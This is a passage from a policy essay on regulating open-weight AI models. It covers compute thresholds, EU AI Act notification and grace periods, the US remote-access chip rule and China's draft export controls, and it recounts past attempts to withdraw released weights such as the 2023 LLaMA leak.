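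The remaining principles are about procedure. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for example when they buy answers from another company's model. They would file an itemised report, and regulators would update the thresholds and accounting rules perhaps every quarter or half-year. A model would be covered if it passed either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Under a law like that, a developer could stay exempt by keeping just one of the two low, using either machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, or human-written data, which is expensive but takes none.

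A full count is harder to game, but it partly measures how much trouble the developer had. A team that fails four times before it succeeds may report five times the compute of a team that succeeds at once, even if its model is no better. The itemised report is probably the most useful of the seven proposals because it lets a regulator subtract the failed runs.

### The two-week notice

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the 10²⁵ condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Mondaq mentions only the first trigger. For large training runs, developers nearly always know beforehand that the model will meet the condition, because they have to reserve the chips and plan the run, as the Act's preamble also notes. In practice, the two weeks start when the developer can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold.

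The duty did not exist when Meta trained the 405B model, but Meta's paper shows when it would have applied. Meta set a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used small trial runs to find the best model size for that budget. It therefore knew before the main run began that the model would use well over 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed Meta reported, the run would have passed 10²⁵ after about 18 days. Even if Meta had waited until then and taken the full two weeks allowed, it would have notified the Commission on day 32 of a run that needed at least 67 days.

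It is harder to say when a developer should have foreseen that it would cross the threshold if it never planned a single large run. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model further. A company that does this repeatedly, or that keeps adding reinforcement learning for as long as the results improve, may approach the threshold in small steps. Such a developer needs a running total of its compute, which is another reason to keep itemised records.

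The developer can keep training while the Commission considers the notice, which is not a request for permission. If the developer intends to publish the weights, an early notice mainly gives the Commission time to ask about those plans while the developer still has the only copy.

### Access to chips

Every large training run needs chips, so a government can first act when the developer buys or rents them. At that stage the developer may not have decided how large the model will be or whether to publish its weights.

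The United States introduced a control of this kind on 19 November 2026. US rules already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

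A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists these as companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for such a company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Suppliers must obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

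The rule's compute threshold applies to speed. It is set at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a data centre needs 758 H100 chips to exceed the threshold.

How much training compute a limit on computing speed allows depends on the length of the run. The threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, a company renting at the threshold for a year could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the EU's threshold. It could repeat GLM-5's pre-training in under nine months but would need about four years for Llama 3.1 405B. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could increase the totals by up to a factor of two, because TPP gives each 8-bit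 operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to train a model like the open ones of early 2026, though slowly, and requires a licence for anything much larger.

The text has some gaps. It does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. According to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, it is unsettled whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each separately, ten companies could each rent 750 H100s from the same operator without a licence.

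Control over most exports ends once the buyer has the goods, but customers rent computing power by the month. Under the new rule, a data centre that already has the chips needs authorisation if it later starts using them to provide this much computing to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get authorisation, according to VOA (2026), and BIS will decide case by case. BIS also says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main user, a claim Morrison Foerster call contestable.

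The licensing test is the same whether or not the customer intends to publish its weights. The rule also abolished the only US export control on model weights, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. That control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and came from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

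### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Two Chinese developers known for open-weight models were soon reported to be running late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports Zhipu AI missing its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source thought the computing rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing, and a source estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027.

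This doesn't show that limiting chips delays open models. The rule had been in force for a week when the story appeared, and data centres already serving Chinese customers had been given 90 days to get a licence. The rule can hardly have delayed GLM-5.5, which was due that same month. The Kimi K4 date is a forecast that depends on a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened.

American companies were making distillation harder at the same time. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, and it blamed Chinese developers including Zhipu and Moonshot. One of the Reuters sources attributed part of the GLM-5.5 delay to better safeguards against distillation, and another said they had also slowed Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

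Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two effects fall mainly on different stages of training. Developers use other models' outputs mostly in post-training, so he expects the safeguards to slow intermediate releases first. Limits on rented computing would do more harm to the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. The distinction is sensible, but GLM-5.5, a flagship, apparently ran into both problems. It also has around 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5, and a run that large may have been late anyway.

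Better evidence may come after February 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, thinks that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two after the deadline, a lack of computing power is the likely cause. If all four slow down together, the safeguards against distillation are a more plausible explanation. This comparison could still mislead, because The Business Times also reports that Moonshot is switching to Google's and Meta's models as sources of training data and looking for computing power in Europe.

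### Splitting the run across many sites

Dean Ball, the co-author of the proposal for regulating companies, doubts that governments can rely on this point of control at all. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, he considers a rule that would make data centres identify any customer who uses more than a certain amount of compute. A customer who knows the limit can avoid the rule by dividing a training run among enough data centres to stay below the limit at each one. Three or four data centres might be enough. In an extreme case, the run could be divided among millions of home computers, though Ball thinks that unlikely.

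Splitting a run affects detection, but it doesn't change the developer's legal position under a law like the EU's, which counts all the compute that goes into a model wherever the chips are. The new American rule also addresses splitting by counting digitally linked data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Lawyers would have to determine whether that definition fits sites that train separately and compare results every few hours.

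The larger obstacle is the network between sites. To keep each site below the American threshold, Meta would have had to spread the 405B's 16,384 chips over 22 sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the weights after every batch, which took about six seconds for the 405B. A full set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes and would take 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Researchers get around this by having each site train separately for hundreds of batches between exchanges, though this may reduce the model's quality.

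The method works on smaller models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the 405B's total. Later runs have probably narrowed the gap. Ball is right that nearly everyone in AI has a reason to improve the method, including Chinese developers who want to make the most of scattered chips. When he wrote, he didn't know whether it would work across data centres with different owners or types of chip.

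Large companies already train across several of their own sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. But a regulator can still question Google, and a few very large buildings are hard to hide. The evasion Ball describes requires renting from dozens of unconnected providers that don't share information with each other. A regulator could respond by lowering the reporting limit, or by having providers report to one office that adds up each customer's compute.

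Small models don't require any such effort. A developer with 757 H100s in one place, the most that the American rule allows without a licence, could repeat the pre-training of Llama 3 8B in about four weeks. Controls on chips would therefore not catch a run of that size, whether or not the developer split it up.

An open developer would also find it harder to keep a large training run hidden, because it eventually publishes the weights. Anyone can then count the parameters and test the model, and a very capable model from a company that never reported a large run will attract questions. Hiding the run could still benefit the developer, because the regulator will have missed its chance to act before release.

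### The start of training

Before a training run begins, a government can require the developer to give notice, write a safety plan and protect the weights from theft. For an open model, this is also the time to decide what the model should not learn, because the developer has to remove dangerous material from the training data before training. Users can strip out refusals added in post-training, but it is harder for them to restore knowledge the model never had.

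SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model above the bill's thresholds, to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The final text defined this as stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and its derivatives where the developer controlled them, so it didn't cover copies on other people's computers. Critics saw the requirement as a threat to open models because a developer can't switch off those copies. Open-source developers had objected to broader wording in earlier drafts, and the sponsors narrowed it.

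The duty would therefore have applied in full to an open developer during training and up to publication. Afterwards it would have covered only the developer's own servers. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut off computing for any customer using enough to train a model above the thresholds. Someone running a downloaded model on a single rented server would have used far less than that.

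A government can still stop a run after it starts, but it can no longer be sure that no dangerous model exists. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals so that they can recover from faults, and each copy is a working model. A 405B run stopped on day 20 would leave a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The end of training

Testers can examine the finished model only after training ends. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the tests need to cover versions a hostile user could make, with the safeguards removed and perhaps with extra training for a harmful task.

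Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes four duties on developers of models with systemic risk. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* confirms that releasing the weights openly does not exempt developers from these duties. All four duties change once the weights are public.

| Article 55 duty | While only the developer has the weights | After publication |
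|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Results can change the model or the decision to publish | Results can lead to warnings and improve later versions |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The developer can retrain the model, limit access or keep the weights private | New safeguards apply only to the developer's own service and to new versions |
| Track and report serious incidents | The developer can monitor use on its own servers | The developer depends on reports from hosts, users, researchers and the press |
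| Protect the model and its infrastructure against attack | Good security can prevent theft of the weights | Security protects only the servers and unpublished versions |

The European Commission's definition of systemic risks includes threats to fundamental rights and safety and loss of control over the model. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to assess these risks for a model it will soon be unable to supervise, which makes the second duty the most demanding. If the tests find a serious danger, the developer has to address it in the model itself or keep the weights private.

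Once the weights exist, a thief who copies them can use them as freely as someone who downloads a published model. But the developer still has the only authorised copy, and everything in the middle column of the table remains possible.

### The decision to publish

A company with a closed model can first give access to a few thousand users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. An open developer can do the same by offering the model through its own service for some weeks before publishing the weights. A regulator could require this trial for models above a compute threshold, which would mean a short delay for everyone who wanted the weights. The trial would reveal ordinary misuse and some unexpected abilities, but it would show little about what people do once they can retrain the model in private.

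SB 1047 would have applied its strictest rule before a model's release. A developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not have made the model public. This rule would have mattered much more to open developers than the shutdown duty, because a model that was acceptable behind a monitored service might pose an unreasonable risk as a download.

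The EU has no equivalent ban on release. A developer that has notified the Commission and carried out its Article 55 duties can publish the weights without waiting for approval, and the Act sets no minimum interval between notification and publication. The Commission can restrict access to a model it considers dangerous. To prevent the first downloads, though, it would have to reach that view before release, largely from evidence the developer had supplied.

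Meta's schedule for the 405B gives an idea of how short the interval can be. The model was still in training on 18 April 2024, and Meta published the weights on 23 July. That left Meta 96 days to finish training, do post-training and run any tests on the final model.

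## Deciding how a new rule treats models already released

Meta had published all three sizes of Llama 3 by July 2024, so a law passed in December 2026 comes too late to require anything of the company before their release. The drafter still has to decide whether the law covers these models. The law can exempt models released before a set date, give their developers a grace period, or cover every model from the day it takes effect.

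Suppose the new law copies the EU's thresholds, with basic duties above 10²³ FLOP and heavier duties for systemic risk above 10²⁵. With a two-year grace period, the options would treat Llama 3 as follows.

| Model | Exemption | Grace period | Covered at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No duties | Documentation and copyright policy by December 2028 | Same duties now |
| Llama 3 70B | No duties | Documentation and copyright policy by December 2028 | Same duties now |
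| Llama 3.1 405B | No duties | All duties by December 2028 | All duties now, including some that Meta can no longer usefully perform |

The choice would matter far more under a cap. If a country adopted MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and also banned possession of models above it, exempting models already released would leave the 70B and 405B legal indefinitely, while covering them immediately would outlaw copies that people had downloaded lawfully.

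### Exempting existing models

Under an exemption, no one has any obligations for the three Llama models, and the regulator needs only their release dates, not evidence of their training compute. Hosting sites usually record the date when a developer uploads a file. To check whether a particular copy is the exempt model, the regulator can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash.

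Developers keep working on their models after release, so a rule that exempts models already released needs to say whether later versions are exempt too. With a cut-off of 1 July 2024, Meta's original Llama 3 8B and 70B files would have been exempt, but the drafter would have had to decide about the 3.1 versions released later that month. If the exemption passes to later versions, a developer can publish a half-trained model just before the cut-off and finish training it afterwards. Restricting the exemption to the exact files released in time prevents this, but it also discourages developers from fixing flaws in old models, because the repaired version would have to meet the new rules.

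Some people who want strict rules for new models have accepted an exemption for old ones. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wanted the government to license frontier AI, and critics in an online discussion objected that its definition would cover too many models. A staff member, speaking personally, replied that the group would make sure to exempt existing open-source models and agreed that recalling them was "intractable". The same person thought it dangerous to open-source models at the current frontier and wanted to stop future releases from going further.

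The staff member also explained that the broad definition determined which models the government would have authority over, and that the government would restrict only some of them. Clearly harmless models that met the definition would get a fast-track exemption. The group also planned to move to tiers, with the lower tiers requiring reporting but no licence.

The argument from intractability is convincing for rules meant to contain the weights, but much weaker for duties such as disclosure and incident reports.

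### The EU's grace period

The EU chose a grace period for models already released. Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and a free download can count. All three Llama models therefore qualify for the grace period, and Meta, as their developer, must bring them into compliance by the 2027 deadline.

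Meta also has to estimate the cumulative compute of models it has already released, which includes more than the main training run. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require developers to count the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic training data, including discarded samples. A developer that kept no record of discarded samples in 2024 will have to make a rough estimate.

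The missing records make no difference for the 70B model. Its main run used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would need another 3.7 × 10²⁴ to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. That is enough computation for the 405B model to generate about 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly a third as many as in the 70B's pre-training set.

Meta must have a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data for each model by August 2027. It may also have to provide technical documentation for the 8B and 70B, even though both are free to download. Their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, which may disqualify the two models from the Act's open-source exemption. The 405B is also subject to the duties for models with systemic risk, unless Meta persuades the Commission that it doesn't belong in that class.

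#### What developers don't have to redo

The guidelines excuse developers of these older models from retraining or unlearning (extra training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge) when they can't undo past actions, when some information about the training data is missing, or when retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Developers must disclose and justify each such gap in their copyright policy and training-data summary.

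Because developers have to explain the gaps in those two documents, the concession seems to cover mainly copyright and training data. It doesn't clearly excuse Meta from changing the 405B if the Commission finds a systemic risk. But retraining would do little to reduce that risk, since people could keep using the original file.

#### When the grace period works like an exemption

Under the guidelines, when a provider challenges the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If the grace period also covers notification, as the wording of Article 111(3) suggests, Meta can wait until 2027 to notify, and the Commission would then compare a three-year-old model with that year's best. The 405B would probably never be subject to the heavier duties unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic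 risk.

The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and counts any later work by the same developer as part of the same model. The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to older models throughout that life, so the grace period might also extend to models that developers released after the cut-off.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is a difficult case. Moonshot released its predecessor, Kimi K2, in July 2025, about three weeks before the cut-off. It then trained K2.5 on another 15 trillion tokens and released it in January 2026. If that training counts as later development of K2, Moonshot has until August 2027 to comply for both models. If it counts as a new pre-training run, the duties for K2.5 applied as soon as Moonshot released it in the EU. The second reading is more sensible, since Meta used the same number of tokens to train its 8B and 70B models from scratch,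 but the guidelines are worded broadly enough to allow the first.

The same definition makes it unclear when the duties end. Developers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life, which includes its use. A company can end the use of a closed model by shutting down the service, but people could still be using the 405B decades from now. On a literal reading, Meta would still have to assess its risks then.

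Developers with a model in training on 2 August 2025 got no grace period. In its guidelines, the Commission asked those who expected difficulties to tell its AI Office how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk.

### Covering every model at once

Immediate coverage gives Meta the same duties as it would have under the grace period, but no time to prepare. Meta is a large company with offices in Europe and America, so a regulator can hold it responsible. Other developers of older models may have closed down, or may be university groups whose members have moved on. Then there may be nobody left to perform the duties, unless the law transfers them to the companies that host the model files.

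A new rule can cover released models without being retroactive, though retroactivity is the usual objection. A law requiring Meta to test its 405B model by next summer would regulate what the company does from now on. Governments often regulate existing property this way, for example by requiring landlords to fit smoke alarms in buildings that were legal without them. A law would be retroactive if it fined Meta for failing to run tests in 2024 that no law then required. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, and many legal systems also disfavor retroactive civil penalties.

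Whether a new duty is fair to Meta depends largely on whether the company can still perform it. Meta can disclose the training compute for its 405B model, test the model with its safeguards removed, and summarise the training data as far as its records allow. It can't protect the published weights from theft, so penalising it for failing to do so would in effect fine it for having published them.

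A new duty also affects businesses that built products on Llama 3 before the rule existed. They may have chosen it partly because they expected it to remain available on the same terms. Asking Meta for a report doesn't harm them, but if the law makes continued supply depend on tests and the model fails, they could have to replace it at short notice. That risk is a better argument for a grace period than the developer's inconvenience.

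The other difficulty is evidence of compute, which puts the most open developers at a disadvantage. Meta's published figures put the 405B clearly above 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral published less about Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but an error of the usual size (a factor of 2.2) would put the true figure just below the threshold. The regulator could order Mistral to produce its records, but it might be unable to get them from a developer that has closed or is based abroad. A law that covers old models therefore needs a way to deal with missing records, or developers will learn to publish less about the next model.

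### An exemption for all published weights

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted all published weights, so it did not need a cutoff date for models already released. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes a draft dated 10 December 2024. The draft required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including foreign models made with US technology. No model that large was known at the time. Developers needed no licence to publish weights, whether the model was old or new.

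The draft's reasons were that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones and that the benefits of letting developers publish then outweighed the risks. Both reasons depended on conditions at the time, so a later government could have used the same reasoning to reach the opposite result if open models had caught up.

The draft also waived the licence requirement for any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one, even if its training compute was above 10²⁶. This makes sense as export policy, since there is little point in blocking the export of a model weaker than one foreigners can already download. But it would also have let one developer loosen the control for everyone. If xAI had published Grok 3's weights, no exporter of a weaker closed model would have needed a licence.

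The draft treated publication more leniently than a private transfer. A company would have needed a licence to send a new model's weights to a single data centre in Singapore, but not to publish them on the internet. The officials presumably expected companies with valuable closed models to keep the weights secret for commercial reasons. That is a reasonable assumption about most American laboratories, but the draft would not have stopped a developer that wanted to give its model away.

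None of the Llama 3 models would have needed a licence, because they were below the compute threshold and Meta had already published them. The rule didn't last long enough to show how the moving threshold would work. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says the rule was rescinded in May 2025, although the control on weights formally remained in the regulations until November 2026.

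### China's draft export rule

China may soon have an export control that treats published AI models differently from unpublished ones. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. MOFCOM's text of the announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes AI technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means.

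A model needs to meet only one of three tests to fall under the proposed licence requirement:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top 10 for certain capabilities.

The control covers the finished weights as well as important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

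As of 20 October, ChinaTalk had found no released Chinese model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that the largest used around 2 × 10²⁵. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test therefore matters most for now, and more models will meet it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

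The exemption covers only published items, not everything connected with a released model. Kimi K3's weights are public, so they fall outside the proposed control, but Moonshot would need a licence to send any private checkpoints or training code to a partner abroad.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ranking test applies at the time of export, so a private model can start out restricted and become exportable once ten better ones exist. ChinaTalk points out, however, that the draft names no organisation to do the ranking, and that models can be ranked on safety, training efficiency or worldwide usage as well as performance. A popular but mediocre model could therefore stay restricted for years.

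The rule wouldn't apply to Llama 3, which isn't a Chinese export. Under a similar rule elsewhere, none of the three models would meet the compute or parameter test. The 405B might have met the ranking test when it was released, but probably wouldn't by mid-2026. Its developer wouldn't need a licence for the weights either way, because they are public.

#### New open releases under the draft

A new open-weight model above the thresholds would need a licence, but the ministry promises to make one easy to get. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that open-sourcing would qualify for automatic licensing, which a ministry spokesperson described as close to approval on filing. Companies could also let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or online service without a licence.

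Automatic licensing is available only for restricted technologies. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by a Chinese law firm, the AI part of the draft would restrict 17 technologies and ban the export of six others. The banned group includes AI-driven tools for generating and varying malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure. A developer whose new model might belong in that group can't count on approval.

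The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared since. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the policy in a state newspaper, describes the rules as still to come. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes them as a proposal.

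One part, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports they had begun but not finished. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of an export to register, and warns companies not to treat the draft's concessions as exemptions that already apply. It is less clear what a developer must do before posting weights for anyone to download. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

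### Releasing before the cut-off

An exemption for models already released most benefits a developer that has nearly finished a model when the law is announced. The developer can avoid the new duties by publishing the model before the cutoff date, but may miss that date if it finishes testing first. ChinaTalk sees this incentive to release before testing is finished in the Chinese draft, because the rule will not cover weights that are public before it becomes final.

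Exempting models released before a set date might pressure developers to release sooner. If the date had been 1 July 2024, the exemption would have covered Meta's original Llama 3 8B and 70B models, but the 405B would have missed it by about three weeks. Meta could have met the date by cutting its tests short.

A developer's incentive to release a model before the cut-off depends on what it would avoid by doing so. The EU's grace period gave models released in time two extra years before some fairly light duties applied, and developers had known the date for a year. OpenAI nevertheless released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, days after the cut-off, though launching a week earlier would have secured the extra time. It had already said it would sign the EU's code of practice, so it may have seen little value in the delay. A cap that permanently exempted models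 already released would create a much stronger incentive, since a developer that missed the date could never release a model above the cap.

Early evidence from China also shows little sign of a rush. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. They also reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Automatic licensing may have removed the reason to hurry, while the threatened ban on attack tools gave companies a reason to be cautious. This evidence covers only a few companies in the first month after the announcement, and they may have had other motives, including pressure from Chinese officials and concern about hackers.

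A drafter can reduce the incentive to release models early by setting the cut-off at the date of the first public proposal instead of the date the law takes effect. Governments sometimes do this with tax changes, so that people can't rearrange their affairs while parliament debates the bill. The drawback is that anyone who releases a model during the debate doesn't yet know what the final law will require. China's registration duty is a mild version of this approach. It applied from the day it was announced, but exporters only have to provide information.

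### The case for covering old models

Releasing a model before a certain date doesn't make it safer. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Any law that took effect in December 2026 and exempted existing models would exempt the one the hackers used. An exemption can also draw users towards older models, because a company choosing between two similar models may prefer the one with fewer legal conditions, even if its developer tested it less.

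A regulator has limited time and can usually do more good by spending it on a model whose weights are still private. Tests might show that Llama 3.1 405B can help with some attack, but the results would change little if newer free models can give the same help.

How much work it takes to apply a new rule to models already released depends on the threshold. Only about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of April 2025, and a regulator could easily ask all their developers for basic information. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover many more models, often from smaller organisations with poorer records, so exempting existing models makes more sense at that level.

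A drafter can also treat each duty separately. The rule could exempt existing models from pre-release notices and tests but still require their developers to disclose training compute and report serious incidents they learn about. A short grace period would give developers time to find their records. If the disclosure and reporting duties applied to models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta would have to perform them for the 405B model but not for the two smaller ones.

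## What happened when released weights were withdrawn

Disclosure and incident reports leave a published model in circulation, so a government worried about Llama 3.1 405B might want Meta to withdraw it. Many people who write about open models expect withdrawal to achieve very little, since anyone who has the file can put it back online. Four cases from 2023 to 2026 can be used to check this. In each, a company took the weights down or tried to, apparently without any government order.

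### How long copying takes

A connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer all 810 gigabytes of the 16-bit 405B in an hour and 48 minutes. Quantisation, or storing each weight in fewer bits as Meta did for its 8-bit version, can shrink the file. At 4 bits per weight, the 405B takes up about 203 gigabytes, though its answers get somewhat worse.

| Model | Size at 16 bits | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Size at 4 bits | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
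|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 4 GB | 32 seconds |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 35 GB | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 1 hour 48 minutes | 203 GB | 27 minutes |

Real downloads are slower than this, but even at a tenth of the speed, the full 405B model would take 18 hours. It fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive.

Someone can upload a copy of released weights to another account or site, which creates a mirror. The hosting site Oxen.ai, for example, has a 16.1-gigabyte copy under the name *Llama-3-1-8B-Instruct*. A company that wants every mirror removed has to find each one and contact its host. Weights shared through BitTorrent have no central host to contact, and they stay available as long as the connected computers together hold every piece of the file.

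Compressed versions are harder to find automatically, because quantisation changes the contents of the file and therefore its hash. A host that searches for exact copies will miss them. One collection, tensorblock's *meta-llama-3.1-8b-GGUF*, offers the 8B model at several levels of compression, including a 6.6-gigabyte file that supposedly loses almost no quality. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing models, reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute models that large companies trained.

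### How many copies of Llama 3 there are

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 476 million downloads of Meta's Llama models from Hugging Face by March 2026. Its list of the most-downloaded models of each size, as of 23 May 2026, includes three versions of the 8B with a total of 237 million downloads, three of the 70B with 31 million, and two of the 405B with 24.5 million. Less popular versions would add to these totals. Meta counts more than 1 billion downloads for the whole Llama collection, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces 1 Billion Downloads for its Open-Source Llama AI Models*.

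People have continued to download Llama even though it has lost its lead to Alibaba's Qwen models. A Hugging Face report from August put Meta's downloads for 2026 at 227 million, as cited in Rai (2026), *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

Nobody knows how many complete copies of the 405B exist, because these statistics count downloads rather than copies. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request to the address where the model files are stored, so automated software tests and repeated requests inflate the numbers. If each of the 20.6 million downloads of the 405B's base version had been a complete 16-bit copy, Hugging Face would have sent out about 17 million terabytes, which is hard to believe. The count can also be too low, since a company may download a model once and run it on thousands of its own machines.

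Counts of derivatives are also uncertain. In July 2026 Hugging Face listed 2,831 models as fine-tuned from the 8B's instruction-following version. One of them, basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, is a compressed build for Apple computers, so the list includes some models that nobody retrained. AI Magazine (2025) reports over 85,000 derivatives of the whole Llama family, though that number may date from 2024. Each derivative is a separate file, usually under an account other than Meta's, and would remain if Meta deleted the original.

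### LLaMA, 2023

Meta's first LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, someone posted a torrent of the whole package on the message board 4chan. The four models total about 236 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

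Meta tried to remove the copies with copyright notices. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes one takedown request against a user's repository, which soon went offline. The head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a notice against a repository called llama-dl, accusing the site of hosting the model or helping people download it. Other users had copied, or forked, the repository. Meta's representative alleged, after reviewing a sample of the forks, that most or all infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

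One letter was enough to get 403 repositories removed from GitHub, but it could not stop people from sharing the files directly, and the torrents remained. Within days of the leak, CyberScoop had found the model easy to download from several torrents, and someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page.

Meta also had a stronger legal position with the first LLaMA than it would have with Llama 3.1, because it never allowed the public to redistribute the first LLaMA, while the Llama 3.1 licence allows redistribution. Meta could still delete its own copy of the 405B model, but it would struggle to claim that someone hosting a mirror in compliance with the licence was infringing its copyright. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all.

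### WizardLM-2, 2024

Researchers at Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and presented it as one of the most powerful open models available. It was online for only a few hours.

Microsoft itself removed WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the team's apology of 16 April. The researchers said they had not released a model for months and had accidentally missed the required toxicity testing, which they were completing quickly.

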